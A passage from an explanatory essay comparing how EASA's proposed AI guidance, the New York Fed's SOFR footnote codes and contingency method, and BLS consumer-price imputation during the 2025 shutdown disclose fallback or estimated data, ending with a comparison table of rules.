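The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for something closer to a live notice in its proposed guidance on AI. In a 2024 concept paper on machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them, EASA asks developers to monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the range of values and the distribution for which its performance is assured. If they don't, the system should notify the user. EASA asks for similar monitoring of outputs. In November 2025, it followed with a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI.

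Such a monitor works well for unfamiliar data. If a landing aid uses camera images and the fog is thicker than in any of its training images, the monitor can detect the difference and warn the pilot.

Checks on input data can easily miss a fallback value because designers choose these values to look normal. Suppose a town's flood model accepts river levels between 0.5 and 6 metres, and the software replaces a missing reading with the seasonal average of 2.10 metres. That value is well within the permitted range, so it passes a range check. A check on the distribution might detect the same average repeated for hours, but probably not its first appearance. A more realistic estimate that varied with rainfall would be even harder to detect.

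The monitor needs the quality flag as well as the number to detect the switch. The permitted conditions could then include a rule like "river level measured within the last hour", which an estimate would fail even if it looked plausible. EASA's approach allows developers to define the limits this way, and EASA should tell them to do so in its final guidance. Under the existing guidance on cockpit displays, designers are already expected to show pilots the loss of an independent sensor, so the idea would be familiar to the companies that have to follow it.

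### Footnotes to an interest rate

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes several interest rates that banks and investors use in contracts. One is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. A borrower with a SOFR loan pays more if the published rate rises, so people need to trust the rate even when some of the data behind it is missing.

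The bank marks such days with a code beside the rate. New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate* (2019) lists the codes:

- *r*: the bank has revised the rate
- *1*: it calculated the rate with reduced volume, meaning fewer transactions than usual
- *2*: it used survey data
- *3*: it repeated the previous day's rate because there was not enough current data

The New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* (2026) shows that the bank still uses these marks. For two related rates based on unsecured loans between banks and other institutions, code 2 means the data came from brokers. If the usual reports for those rates are unavailable or insufficient, the bank may use brokers' data or, in extraordinary circumstances, the previous day's rate. In each case, it promises that "the change in data source will be noted when the rate is published".

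The New York Fed first needed its contingency method for SOFR on the morning of Monday 3 June 2019, according to its slides, when it lost access to one of the three primary data sources for the rate for Friday 31 May. Its fallback source was a daily survey in which *primary dealers*, the firms that trade directly with the bank, report their own overnight borrowing and lending.

*How the New York Fed produces SOFR in a contingency* describes the calculation. The bank took the most recent primary data for the missing part of the market and adjusted each transaction by the change in rates in the survey. If $r_i$ is the rate on transaction $i$ in those older data, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the survey rates for the older day and the missing day, the estimated rate is

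$$\hat r_i = r_i + (s_1 - s_0).$$

For example, if a transaction had a rate of 2.40 percent and the survey rate rose by 0.03 percentage points, the bank would enter the transaction at 2.43 percent. The bank then combined these estimates with the current data from the rest of the market. It published SOFR as expected that day, with a footnote disclosing the contingency procedure.

This is a good fallback because it combines detailed old data with a current measure of how the market has moved. The disclosure is also good because it reaches everyone at the same time as the number and distinguishes a survey-based estimate from a repeated value. But code 2 doesn't show how much of the rate came from the survey or how far off the rate might be.

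The mark can also disappear when someone reuses the number. According to the New York Fed's *IOSCO Statement of Compliance* (2026), the bank calculates longer-term averages of SOFR only from the published daily values. A contingency rate enters these averages like any other value. The effect is usually small. If a Friday rate that also counts for the weekend were wrong by 0.03 percentage points, a 30-day average would be off by about $0.03 \times 3/30 = 0.003$ points. Attaching a notice to every average that contains one estimated day would therefore make little sense.

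A borrower can do little with the footnote, because her contract normally uses the published rate whatever its source. The footnote is more useful to an analyst who sees a sudden jump in the rate and wants to know whether the market moved or the method changed.

### Missing prices and the 2025 shutdown

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) faces the same problem on a larger scale when it calculates the consumer price index, the main measure of American inflation. Its staff collect many thousands of prices and rents, and some are missing every month. If a shop doesn't report the price of a jacket, BLS normally estimates, or imputes, the price change from similar items in the same area. If it has too few of those, it uses a wider category or region, a method it calls *different-cell imputation*.

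BLS publishes how often it uses this cruder method. That rate rose sharply in 2025, when the bureau was short of staff and suspended price collection in a few cities. Economists could see that the index had become less certain, but people who looked up only the inflation rate could not, because the information about imputation was on another page.

The government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 created a much larger gap. BLS collected no survey prices for October and could not collect them retroactively. It published no overall index for that month, and its tables show a blank with a note explaining the cause.

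To calculate later figures, BLS substituted September's survey data for October's, which amounts to assuming that those prices did not change. This mattered most for housing. BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six groups and surveys each group every six months, so it could not replace the missing October rents in November. The index understated rents until the October group's next survey in April 2026.

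Housing rents, including the estimated rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes, make up about a third of the index. If rents rose by 0.3 percent in October but were recorded as unchanged, the overall index would be about 0.1 percent too low. An error of that size could change a decision about interest rates if the central bank was already undecided, although its economists would know about the problem and could adjust for it.

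BLS explained the carried-forward data in notes on its website. The table itself showed a blank for October, but only people who read the notes could see that the carried-forward data affected later months. Unlike the blank, this effect could mislead readers, so a footnote on the affected housing figures until April would have been better.

### The rules compared

The New York Fed and the IMO name the fallback because they know in advance which sources can fail and what will replace them. The AI Act covers uses from face recognition to loan decisions, so its language has to be more general. The entries for the AI Act and EASA describe what the rules will require once they take effect.

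| Rule or practice | Who tells whom | About what | When | Is the fallback named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO navigation standard | The navigation system tells the bridge crew | Invalid or missing data, and the fallback in use | At the failure and for as long as it lasts | Yes |
| FDA guidance, for software outside device regulation | The software tells the health professional | Missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | With the recommendation | Only implied |
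| AI Act, Article 12 | The system records it in a log | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Automatically, during use | Only implied |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider tells the deployer | Expected accuracy and what can affect it | In the instructions for use | Only implied |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider's design informs the person overseeing the system | Anomalies and malfunctions | During use, at no set moment | Only implied |
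| EASA's proposed AI guidance | The system tells its user | Inputs outside the limits for assured performance | During use | Only implied, and a plausible value may pass |
| New York Fed reference rates | The bank tells the public | Reduced volume, survey or broker data, or a repeated rate | With each published rate | Yes |
| BLS consumer prices | The bureau tells the public | Missing months and imputed prices | In the table for a missing month, in separate notes for imputation | Yes, but not beside each figure |
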